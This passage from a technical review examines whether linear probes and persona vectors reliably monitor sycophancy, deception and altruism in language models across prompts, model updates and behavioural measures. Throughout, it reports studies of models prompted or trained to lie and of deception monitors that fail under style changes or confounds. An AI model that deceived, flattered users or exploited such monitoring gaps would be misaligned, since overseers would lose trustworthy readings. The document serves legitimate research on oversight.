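The 0.797 is an optimistic estimate of what a developer would achieve, because the researchers chose each dataset's best pair after seeing the results on that dataset, and the best of many candidates is partly lucky. To test how much luck mattered, they chose the best pair on half of a dataset and ranked all the pairs on the other half, using ten random splits. The chosen pair came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. The average rank correlation between the halves was 0.69, but it was only 0.20 for doubling down on a lie. The differences between pairs are therefore mostly real, but on some datasets a first-place result is weak evidence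 that a pair is the best.

The researchers also generated new responses for each of 16 kinds of deception to test whether a developer could choose the right prompt pair in advance. The probe trained on the matching pair beat the default in 12 cases and was among the three best in eight. These tests favored the matching probe, because the researchers had instructed the model to deceive in the way named in the training prompt. Differences between a deployed chatbot's responses would be less clear-cut.

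The search for a single better prompt pair is weaker evidence that no such pair exists. It used 150 responses, 25 honest and 25 deceptive from each of three datasets. An AUROC of 0.7 on 50 responses has a standard error of about 0.07. On one dataset, the game of convincing others, the default pair already scored 0.984, which left almost no room to tell good candidates apart. A larger and harder validation set might have found a pair that gained more than 0.032.

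Finally, Natarajan and colleagues compared the probes' scores, which is closer to what matters for trait readings, by correlating every pair of probes across all the test responses. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another, so differently worded extraction prompts can give nearly interchangeable scores. Another six, including those for concealment, partial truths and overt lies, had a correlation of 0.53 within their group, which means one probe's score accounts for only about 28% of the variance in another's. The probe for counterfeiting didn't fit into any group.

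Despite the low AUROCs, the activations contained enough information to separate the two groups of responses. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset's responses and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Such a probe can exploit any difference between the two groups in that dataset, even an accidental one, so these results don't show that a direction for deception in general exists. They do suggest that a developer with even a modest number of labeled examples of the flattery that worries them could use them to choose between instruction pairs, instead of relying on whichever pair came first.

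## Whether a direction keeps its meaning in new contexts and new model versions

Developers apply a trait vector to material that wasn't used to build it. The chatbot may have a new system prompt, its users may raise new subjects, and the update being tested is a different model from the one whose activations were used to build the vector. Readings from two such settings are comparable only if equal readings mean equal levels of the trait in both. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they test for it when, for example, they translate a questionnaire and want to compare scores between countries.

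### What a comparison requires

Write $T$ for the true level of the trait in a response and $s_c$ for its reading in setting $c$, which could be a system prompt or a model version. If the reading rises in a straight line with the trait, then apart from noise

$$s_c = b_c + k_c T$$

where $b_c$ is the reading when the trait is absent and $k_c$ is the number of points the reading gains per unit of the trait. Equal readings mean equal trait levels only if $b$ and $k$ are the same in both settings.

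In the running example, the update raised the chatbot's flattery reading from 3.4 to 5.6. Suppose the new version also came with a longer system prompt, which added (1.32, 1.76) to every activation. This shift has length 2.2 and points in the same direction as the vector (3, 4), so it raises every reading by 2.2. The reading would then go from 3.4 to 5.6 even if the chatbot's responses were as frank as before.

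Reference texts can expose such an offset. If the developer feeds the same frank and flattering responses through both versions, their average readings rise from 2.8 and 7.8 to 5.0 and 10.0. The chatbot is then 12% of the way from frank to flattering both before and after the update. Two reference points also correct for a change in $k$, but only if the texts have the same trait level in both settings. Even though the words are identical, a model trained to be frank may process a gushing response as something it would never write, and that could affect the reading.

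Most studies of transfer report AUROC, which depends only on ranking and so can't detect a constant shift in the readings. A high AUROC under a new prompt shows that the vector still separates flattering from frank responses there, but a reading of 5.6 may not mean the same thing under both prompts.

### New prompts

Tan and colleagues, whose steering tests on 40 datasets are described earlier, also tested their vectors under changed prompts. They built a vector with the ordinary prompt, then steered with it after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, either as the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. They also built vectors with an encouraging system prompt and tested them with a discouraging user message, and the reverse. Steering mostly worked well in the new setting on the datasets where it had worked well in the original one. The rank correlation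 between the two settings was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5.

A rank correlation would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect, so Tan and colleagues also calculated a relative steerability,

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

where $s(v_A, D_B)$ is the slope in setting $B$ with a vector built in setting $A$, and $s(v_B, D_B)$ is the slope with a vector built in $B$ itself. If the old vector has a slope of 0.6 under a new prompt and a vector built under that prompt has a slope of 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.75. It tended to be lower when the model's unsteered behavior differed more between the two prompts, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen.

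These correlations are weak, but Tan and colleagues consider them a problem because people usually steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do. Monitoring could have the same problem, because a developer most needs a dependable reading when the chatbot's behavior has changed, and that is when an old vector is least likely to give an accurate one. This assumes that readings transfer the way steering effects do, which these experiments did not test.

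*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to predict which labels apply to an input from the activation at the last token of the prompt. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the probe finds (1 is perfect). Scores were between 0.77 and 0.83 with the original prompt and between 0.16 and 0.73 with adapted versions. Padding of the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the adapted instructions changed how the model does the task.

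Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on a cutoff between yes and no, so a constant offset in the probe's readings can lower it even when the probe still ranks the inputs correctly. A drop in F1 could therefore come from an offset or from a real loss of meaning. Either would distort a comparison of readings under an old system prompt and a new one, so a developer who lengthened the prompt would need reference readings under both.

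Choosing a vector for its steering effect may make it less stable. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared function vectors, which condense worked examples of a task, with concept vectors, which represent the underlying concept more uniformly across formats. Function vectors gave the largest gains when the test prompts had the same format as the prompts used to build them. When the vectors were built from French or multiple-choice versions of the questions, function vectors often lost their effect, while concept vectors more often kept a positive one. The study tested simple concepts, not character traits, but a developer who picks the layer and prompts that steer best in one format could likewise get a vector that works less well in others.

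### Two clusters of sycophancy

A direction can also be less reliable on new subjects, because users may bring out a kind of sycophancy that the extraction questions didn't cover. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.2-3B. They had the model answer 12 questions in the role of five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five others, such as a skeptic and a blunt advisor. They averaged the activations for each character, then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the characters differed most. A response's projections onto these directions are its persona coordinates.

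They also trained ordinary probes on each of five sycophancy datasets and tested every probe on all five. The datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. Probes that used only the first three persona coordinates transferred better between the clusters than probes on the full activations, but some did worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

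If the clusters are real, a vector built from questions in one cluster could miss a rise in the other kind of sycophancy. The individual results are imprecise, though, because each test set holds only 22 to 40 items. For an AUROC of $A$ on $n$ positive and $n$ negative items, the usual approximation to the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n^2}}$$

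with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For an AUROC of 0.8 on 40 balanced items, $n$ is 20, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. The standard error is √(2.02/400), or about 0.07, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.94. With 22 items, the standard error is about 0.10.

The score from one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence. The clusters are more believable because they rest on all 25 combinations of training and test data. Their cause is less clear, because three of the five datasets come from the same collection, ELEPHANT. If those three make up one cluster, the probes may be responding to a shared format rather than to a kind of sycophancy.

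A direction for even one narrow kind of sycophancy can transfer poorly to new questions. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user expresses doubt. Its probe directions came from TruthfulQA, and steering against them in Llama 3.2 cut the share of abandoned answers on that dataset from 51.7% to 25.0%. The same steering cut the share only from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC, which are both sets of exam questions. In Gemma 3, the reduction was 6.3 percentage points on TruthfulQA, 7.6 on MMLU and 0.9 on ARC.

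*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors for one behavior derived from different cues and question sets. The vectors for different cues shared a direction only in the model where steering affected behavior. In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors from two question sets pointed in similar directions, but the vector from a third set did not. The third vector came from an early layer, so either the layer or the questions may explain the difference.

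### When two labels always agree

Some vectors stop working in a new context because their training examples never distinguished the trait from something else. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that isolates this problem. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, and the letters assigned to 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe can't just learn which letter the model will write.

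Now suppose a researcher trains a probe for the truth on the ally trials only. On every one of these trials, the true bit is also the answer that the game calls for, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the expected answer would be trained on identical labels and come out identical. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Any score that ranks the trials correctly for one label ranks them in reverse for the other, so

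$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected}} = 1$$

on those trials. A probe that turned out to follow the expected answer would look like a truth probe that had gone badly wrong.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

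The second probe had advantages besides the separated labels. It used about twice as many training examples, and it needed labeled examples of lying, which a developer may not have for a model nobody has caught lying. The bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy. The failure also doesn't always happen. In two models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally probe still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this problem explains earlier failures, such as the AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues reported for prompted deception. The experiment does show that an AUROC below 0.5 doesn't prove that a model no longer represents the truth.

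A sycophancy recipe can have the same flaw. Suppose the user holds a mistaken opinion in every extraction question, so the sycophantic response agrees with the user and states a falsehood, while the frank response does neither. Let the first entry of the activation be 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and the second be 1 for a falsehood and −1 for a truth. Sycophantic responses are at (1, 1) and frank ones at (−1, −1), so their difference, the sycophancy vector, is (2, 2), which weights agreement and falsehood equally. If an update makes the chatbot state more falsehoods without agreeing more often, the reading rises and the developer records an increase in sycophancy.

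Adding questions in which the user is right fixes this. On those questions, agreement is at (1, −1) and disagreement at (−1, 1), so the difference is (2, −2). Averaging the differences from the two kinds of question gives (2, 0), which responds only to agreement.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) separated truth from expectation in a much larger model by telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user had asked for. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance on the resulting dataset (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which means it usually scored false statements above true ones.

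### Training on varied material

More varied training examples can repair some of these failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters to distinguish responses given under an honest system prompt from those given under a deceptive one. On ordinary text, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every model size. When Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang or sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

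Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data and not from the way large models represent deception. This looks partly right, but most of the largest model's improvement came with a change of layer. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of 27, and a probe trained there without any extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Adding the extra styles raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983.

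The new probe may also be detecting the instruction to lie rather than deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite that instruction. A probe trained on ordinary text separated both these correct answers and real lies from honest responses with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar thinks the probes trained on varied styles may likewise have learned a more robust signal of the deceptive prompt.

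The added examples varied the style but kept the contrast between an honest and a deceptive instruction, so they could separate deception from style but not from the instruction. Persona vectors have the same weakness because the method for extracting them also uses opposite instructions, and adding more questions or styles would not fix this. A developer could look for the problem by checking the vector on flattering and frank responses that the model wrote without being instructed to flatter or be frank.

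Varied training data also helped a probe work across types of truth. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, including lies told to please a user, and it did well on every dataset. They still warn that a probe trained on many types of deception could miss a new one.

### How chat training moves sycophancy

An update can change how traits are related inside the model. Ying and colleagues compared base models with the chat models built from them. To collect examples of sycophancy, they recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked each question again after the user had claimed relevant expertise and endorsed a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie and paired it with a case in which the model kept its own answer.

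Probes trained on four other types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and for the other types of truth were also less similar after chat training, and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

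That explanation is speculative, because the experiment did not test whether the change in directions causes any sycophancy. The size of the shift is also uncertain. The examples are a model's own answers, so if the base and chat versions each supplied their own, part of the gap may come from differences in the examples. However, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* also found the separation in chat models. Its sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 with an earlier set of truthfulness directions. Steering Gemma 3 along the truthfulness directions made its answers more accurate, but it still abandoned correct answers about as often when users objected.

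A developer therefore can't count on a general honesty vector to detect sycophancy, and the vector may do so less well after chat training than before. This result concerns how two traits relate within each model version. The evidence is more encouraging on the separate question of whether a vector for one trait still works after an update.

### Carrying a vector across training

*Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes for the authorship of a text and applied them across base models and their fully trained successors. The probes lost little at the tokens of the text itself, where the discriminability index $d'$, averaged over models, fell by no more than 0.15 at any depth. A fall from 2 to 1.85 would lower the AUROC from about 0.92 to 0.90. The drop in $d'$ was 0.10 or less in 94% of model and layer combinations, but reached 0.54 in the top layers of OLMo 2.

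Probe results were less stable at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of the six model families, even probes trained and tested on the same version separated the texts less well there after chat training. In Gemma 3 4B, $d'$ fell by 0.52 on newspaper segments and by 0.90 on textbook summaries. If trait vectors behave like these probes, readings averaged over the tokens of a response should be more stable across model updates than readings from the last token of a prompt.

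*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The probes transferred even though the representations had rotated, so a measured change in the activations doesn't by itself mean that a probe has stopped working. The paper left out models trained further by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had barely moved, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's. A developer whose update changed the model this little would have little reason to build a new vector.

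Probes can also keep working over much longer stretches of training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes early in pretraining to predict whether a model would do well on benchmark questions. One kind of probe still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the end of training, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56, so a probe's reliability can depend on its design as well as on how much the model changes.

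Vectors also mostly keep their steering effect across model versions, but this depends on the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took persona vectors from successive stages of the pretraining of Apertus-8B and used them to steer the finished chat model. Vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly worked even when they came from early stages. Vectors for evil had almost no effect when they came from before about 13 trillion tokens of training. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning usually kept part of their benefit when the researchers moved them between the base, chat and mathematics versions of a model. The "evil" vector that Zeng and colleagues took from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b also steered the original model. A vector that still steers after an update may give different readings, for the same reasons that a vector can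 steer a trait without measuring it.

### The old vector, the new vector or both

After an update, the developer can keep the old vector, build a new one from the new version or use both. Each option can give misleading results. The old vector may no longer match the new version's direction for flattery. A new vector has a new scale, and the persona-vector recipe makes this worse because it uses the model's own responses. If the update made the chatbot flattering even when told to be frank, its responses to instructions to flatter and to be frank would differ less, and the new vector would partly reflect the change the developer wants to measure. Building both vectors from the same fixed set of texts avoids this problem.

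Suppose frank texts average (2, 2) in both model versions, but flattering texts average (5, 6) in the old version and (6, 5) in the new one. The vector from frank to flattering is then (3, 4) in the old version and (4, 3) in the new one, and the cosine between them is 0.96. The chatbot's own responses average (3, 2) before the update and (5, 1) after it. The table shows how far the chatbot's average is along the direction from frank to flattering, using each version's averages for the reference texts.

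| Vector | Old version | New version | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old vector for both | 12% | 21% | 9 points |
| New vector for both | 17% | 36% | 19 points |
| Each version's own vector | 12% | 36% | 24 points |

All three methods indicate that the chatbot became more flattering, so the developer can be fairly confident of the direction of the change. Its measured size depends heavily on which vector the developer uses, even though the two vectors are nearly parallel.

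Jayabahu found a much larger disagreement of this kind in a real model, using different system prompts instead of different versions. Across 14 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, probes retrained on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, as if some prompts had reversed the representation of truth. A single probe, trained once on a reference prompt and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from the retraining. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on the ally trials.

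This favors keeping the old vector, but a frozen vector can also fail. Jayabahu applied a probe from the game with the stated bit to one in which the model had to work the bit out. In one model, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while a retrained probe reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting the frozen and retrained probes side by side. If the two agreed on a trait, a measured change would be more credible. If they disagreed, the developer would need labeled examples from the new version to find out which one still separated flattering responses from frank ones.

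Ying and colleagues compared directions with a cosine that gives more weight to the dimensions along which the test activations vary most. This weighted cosine was a much better predictor of how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another ($R^2 = 0.98$) than the ordinary cosine ($R^2 = 0.56$). It has the same form as the correlation $\rho$ between two readings in the previous section, so a developer could calculate it for the old and new vectors from the new version's unlabeled responses. However, Ying and colleagues tested it across datasets, not versions. Two vectors could also agree because they share a confound, so a high value would not show that either one measures the trait.

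The developer also has to separate the update's effect from the system prompt's. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) has a suitable design, though it measured beliefs, not traits. It fitted a probe on the unmodified model, checked that the probe generalized, then froze it and scored several fine-tuned versions, each under a plain prompt and three system prompts. A similar grid of versions and prompts would show whether the chatbot's reading rises with the update under every prompt, or only when the new version runs with its new prompt.

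An old vector can't be used in a new model whose activations are a different size, because it has the wrong number of entries. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes describing a direction by its relation to the activations for a shared set of anchor inputs, averaging that description over several source models, and rebuilding the direction from the new model's activations for the same anchors. This requires no labeled examples of the trait for the new model. However, the method depends on the anchors relating to the trait in similar ways in the source models and the new model, and a developer would need labeled examples to check that.

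## How trait readings compare with what the model does

To check a vector on a new model version, a developer needs responses labeled for how strongly they show the trait, and the labels have to come from the model's behavior. Different ways of scoring behavior don't always agree. Sun and Zhang measured altruism in their economic games in three ways: the trait reading, GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the text, and the model's choice.

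A developer could measure sycophancy in the same three ways. They could take a reading from a sycophancy vector, have a judge model rate the chatbot's responses, and look at a choice with consequences, such as the grade the chatbot gives a user's essay when that grade counts. The judge would need a definition, such as the one in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which describes a response that puts pleasing the user first through "excessive agreement, praise, and validation".

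If the vector reading agrees with the judge's rating, the vector tracks how the text sounds to the judge. If the rating agrees with the model's choice, the model's words are a fair guide to its actions, but this shows nothing about the vector. A developer who wants to use readings as a warning of harmful behavior needs them to agree with the model's choices.

Agreement between two of these pairs doesn't guarantee agreement in the remaining one. Write $r_1$ for the correlation between the reading and the rating, and $r_2$ for the correlation between the rating and the choice. The correlation between the reading and the choice can then be anywhere in the range

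$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

With $r_1 = 0.8$ and $r_2 = 0.6$, the correlation between the vector's readings and the model's choices could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. So the readings could track a judge's ratings well, and the ratings could track the choices moderately well, even if the readings and the choices were uncorrelated.

### Altruism in economic games

Sun and Zhang used six games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the Apology Game, it has caused the other player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay back. The other four were the Ultimatum Game, the Trust Game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about sharing a lake's fish. The model played each game 50 times under each of eleven conditions: the five altruistic prefixes, the five self-interested ones and no prefix.

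Games in which the altruistic prefixes produced higher ratings also had higher readings. But responses without a prefix had about the same ratings and readings as responses under the self-interested prefixes. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism, so that the vector detects generosity but not selfishness. If the second explanation is right, an update that made a chatbot more selfish could leave its altruism reading unchanged. The judge's ratings would not have revealed the change either, since they were also about the same with the self-interested prefixes as without a prefix.

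These results compare averages for whole conditions, which is a lenient test. Suppose an altruistic prefix adds 10 to every reading and $30 to every gift. The averages would be perfectly correlated even if the reading had no relation to the size of the gift among the 50 responses to the same prompt. The reading might only reflect the instruction, as the deception probes in the previous two sections may have done. Comparing readings and gifts within each condition would test whether the reading is related to the gift itself or only to the instruction.

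Steering raised the average amount the model gave away in the Dictator Game from $15 without steering to $55 at a strength of 3. Its reasoning also changed, with the word "utility" appearing 1.5 times per response at a strength of −3 and 0.02 times at 3. The dollar amounts don't depend on a judge's opinion, so they are good evidence that the vector influences more than the wording.

Negative steering had less consistent effects. Down to a strength of −2, it made the model slightly more self-interested, but stronger negative steering raised the model's offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games. Subtracting more of the vector necessarily lowers the reading at that layer, so in this range the reading and the model's choices would move in opposite directions. Strong steering also made responses less coherent, and some of the model's stated reasons no longer matched its decisions. The reversal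 may therefore be a side effect of disrupting the model that would not happen after an ordinary update.

### Where ratings and choices part

In the Apology Game, the altruism rating tripled between strengths of 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only 50%. Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that the model's rhetoric changed more than its behavior. The percentages are weak evidence for that because they depend on the starting points. For example, a rating that rose from 20 to 60 would have tripled and an offer that rose from $60 to $90 would have grown by half, but the increases would be 40 points and $30 on scales that both end at 100. A judge looking for help given without expecting anything in return could also reasonably give a low rating to someone who is repaying damage, however much they repay. A strength of 5 is also outside the range of −3 to 3 that the paper concentrates on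 because the model loses coherence at higher strengths.

The experiments on forgiveness give better evidence. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios where another player had usually behaved badly. Steering toward forgiveness raised the judge's ratings in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, a punishment game and a partner-choice game.

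The trust games show how this happened. The model can invest with a player who kept everything last time. At high steering strengths, it talked about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious $30 or so, which the judge rated as highly forgiving. Without steering, the model more often sympathized with the other player's difficulties and focused on what it might gain by investing.

Sending less money is an ambiguous sign, because a person can forgive someone and still be careful about lending to them. The punishment game is a clearer test. The other player has taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Paying for revenge more often is hard to describe as forgiveness, whatever the model writes alongside its choice.

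Here the ratings conflict with the choices. The paper's readings come from the experiment with prefixes, so it doesn't directly show a reading that fails to predict a choice. But steering along the forgiveness vector raises the forgiveness reading by construction, so a developer who took readings from the steered model would see that reading rise while the model punished more.

GPT-4.1-mini also extracted the decision from each response, which carries little risk because anyone can check a dollar amount against the text. The circularity mentioned in the first section is more of a problem, because the same judge selected the responses for each vector and rated the games. If the judge gives high scores to warm wording, the selected responses will be warm, the vector will point toward warm wording, and the judge will score warm wording highly again in the games. The reading and the rating would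 then agree even if neither was related to giving.

Sun and Zhang recommend using human raters or other judge models. This may matter more for the ratings than for the selection, because replacing the judge in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' work changed the scores much more than the vectors. But the vectors could be similar because both judges share a bias toward warm wording.

The games also show that one trait name can cover distinct tendencies. Sun and Zhang built a second vector for expecting altruism from others. Steering with it changed the model's predictions of what the other player would do more than steering with the original altruism vector did. The model seems to represent its own generosity and other people's at least partly separately, so a vector built from general text about kindness could mix the two.

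### Trait levels written into system prompts

Karny and colleagues tested their readings on the same system prompts they had used to choose a layer. Each prompt was written to show a trait at a level from 1 to 5, and each trait had 25 prompts, five at each level. For each trait, they fitted a straight line to the readings against the levels. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the readings that the line explains.

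An $R^2$ is easier to interpret as an error in levels. If the levels have a standard deviation of $\sigma_L$, the scatter around the line, converted into levels, is

$$d = \sigma_L \sqrt{\frac{1 - R^2}{R^2}}$$

For five equally common levels, $\sigma_L$ is √2, or about 1.41.

| Trait | $R^2$ | Scatter in levels (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humor, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.9 to 0.5 |
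| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 | about 1.2 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | about 2.0 |

The sycophancy reading could distinguish a prompt at level 1 from one at level 5, but it would often misorder prompts at levels 2 and 3. The hallucination reading was worse, which Karny and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of bringing out hallucination consistently. These values are probably somewhat high because the layer was chosen using the same prompts, though using one layer for every trait limits how much any one trait's value is inflated.

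The fits were much better in a 2026 follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn. It used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 100 prompts per trait at levels from 1 to 10. It took readings at the end of a user's message. The $R^2$ was at least 0.90 for all six traits, including sycophancy. Three people rated a sample of 60 prompts to check that the levels were realistic, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average.

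Both studies take the reading before the model responds and compare it with the description of the trait in the model's instructions. A model could accurately represent an instruction to be slightly sycophantic and then fail to follow it. The human check doesn't rule this out, because the raters judged the prompts, not the responses.

The range of levels also flatters the fits. In the 2026 study, level 1 was the most extreme opposite of the trait and level 10 the most extreme form of it, while two versions of a real chatbot might differ by a fraction of a level. Ten equally common levels have a variance of 8.25, so an $R^2$ of 0.90 corresponds to a scatter of about 0.96 levels. Suppose a developer compares many ordinary chatbots whose sycophancy is spread evenly over a single level, a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. With the same scatter,

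$$R^2 = \frac{0.083}{0.083 + 0.96^2} \approx 0.08$$

The same instrument now explains 8% of the variance instead of 90%. With the scatter from the 2025 sycophancy fit, it would explain about 5% among chatbots spread over one of the five levels.

This calculation is too pessimistic for comparing two versions of one chatbot. Some of the scatter comes from the wording of each prompt, and giving both versions the same prompts would remove much of that. How much would remain depends on how similarly the two versions respond to the wording, which neither study tested.

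Simulated conversations in the 2026 study by Karny and colleagues give some evidence on smaller changes. The researchers generated user messages meant to bring out each trait or its opposite and recorded how far the trait's reading moved, rescaled by that trait's most extreme values. Messages meant to bring out empathy raised its reading by 0.66 in an assistant and 0.69 in a role-playing character. Those meant to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy reading by only 0.06 and 0.14, although those meant to bring out honesty lowered it by 0.23 and 0.14.

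All these changes were in the intended direction, and Karny and colleagues treat that as validation. But the small rise for sycophancy has at least two explanations. The messages may have failed to make the model more sycophantic, in which case the low reading was accurate. Or the vector, which came from system prompts that told the model to be sycophantic, may respond weakly when a user coaxes the model into sycophancy. Rating the responses to those messages would help distinguish these explanations.

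### Readings as the standard for people

The same study treated the model's readings as the truth when it scored people's judgments. After chatting with a bot for ten minutes, 246 participants rated its traits. Some could see the readings on a chart, either for the system prompt alone or updated after every message, and a control group could not. The study defined each participant's error as the distance between their ratings and the readings. Participants who saw a chart had smaller errors, which means their ratings were closer to the readings but not necessarily more accurate.

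This shows that people could understand and use the chart, but not that the chart was accurate, because people who copied a misleading chart would also have had smaller errors. In the 2025 study, participants predicted their chatbot's traits from its system prompt, and their predictions did not match the readings on eleven of fifteen traits. Karny and colleagues concluded that users misjudge chatbots, but the data fit equally well with the readings being wrong about how the chatbot will behave. Participants made these predictions before chatting, so they were plausibly mistaken, though only a separate measure of the chatbot's behavior could show whether they or the readings were wrong.

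Karny and colleagues don't score the text because a model might give in to a user's bias at the expense of accuracy without its response showing it, and a judge who reads only the response would miss this. That is a good reason to want an internal measure, but it makes the measure harder to validate, since ratings of the text can't confirm something that doesn't appear there. The model's choices can sometimes confirm it. If a chatbot praises every essay in the same measured tone but gives higher marks when the user hopes for them, the marks would show the sycophancy.

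### Questionnaires and prompts that move the score

The case for trait readings is stronger when the alternative is a questionnaire, in which the model rates itself on statements about personality. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave two standard questionnaires to open models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. One covers the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the questions in 250 random orders and reworded each question in 100 ways.

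Changing only the order of the questions could shift a trait score substantially. In the main experiments, the models always chose the most probable next token, so the variation did not come from random sampling. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Reasoning before answering usually made the answers vary more. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model, such as replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers more consistent.

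A trait score probably varies by less than 0.3, because Tosato and colleagues measure variability mainly for individual questions, and the 44-question Big Five questionnaire has about nine per trait. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, an average over nine questions has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9, or 0.1. But a new order could push all the answers for a trait the same way, and averaging would then help much less. The 2026 paper also warns that a model's account of itself may not match its behavior.

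Scores on behavioral tests of sycophancy also vary with the prompt's wording. *SyPS* (2026) scored models on several datasets with different versions of each prompt, including some in which the user seeks validation and some that discourage sycophancy. On one dataset, several models' scores changed a great deal between versions, while on another, scores stayed high almost regardless of the prompt. Not all of this variation is error. If a chatbot flatters only users who ask for validation, a measure that gave the same score under every prompt would miss that pattern.

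Some researchers use questionnaires to validate vectors. Feng and colleagues steered a model with their personality vectors and had it complete a version of the 44-question test. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. The vectors predictably changed how the model described itself.

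Vectors that change a model's answers about a trait may not change what the model does. In the risk-taking experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, vectors built from descriptions of people changed the models' answers to questionnaires but not how the models played. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) raises the same concern about vectors built from questionnaires, trait descriptions or the last tokens of a response. Such vectors may represent a pattern of behavior, or only the form in which the model usually expresses a trait.

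### Interpolating along a persona vector

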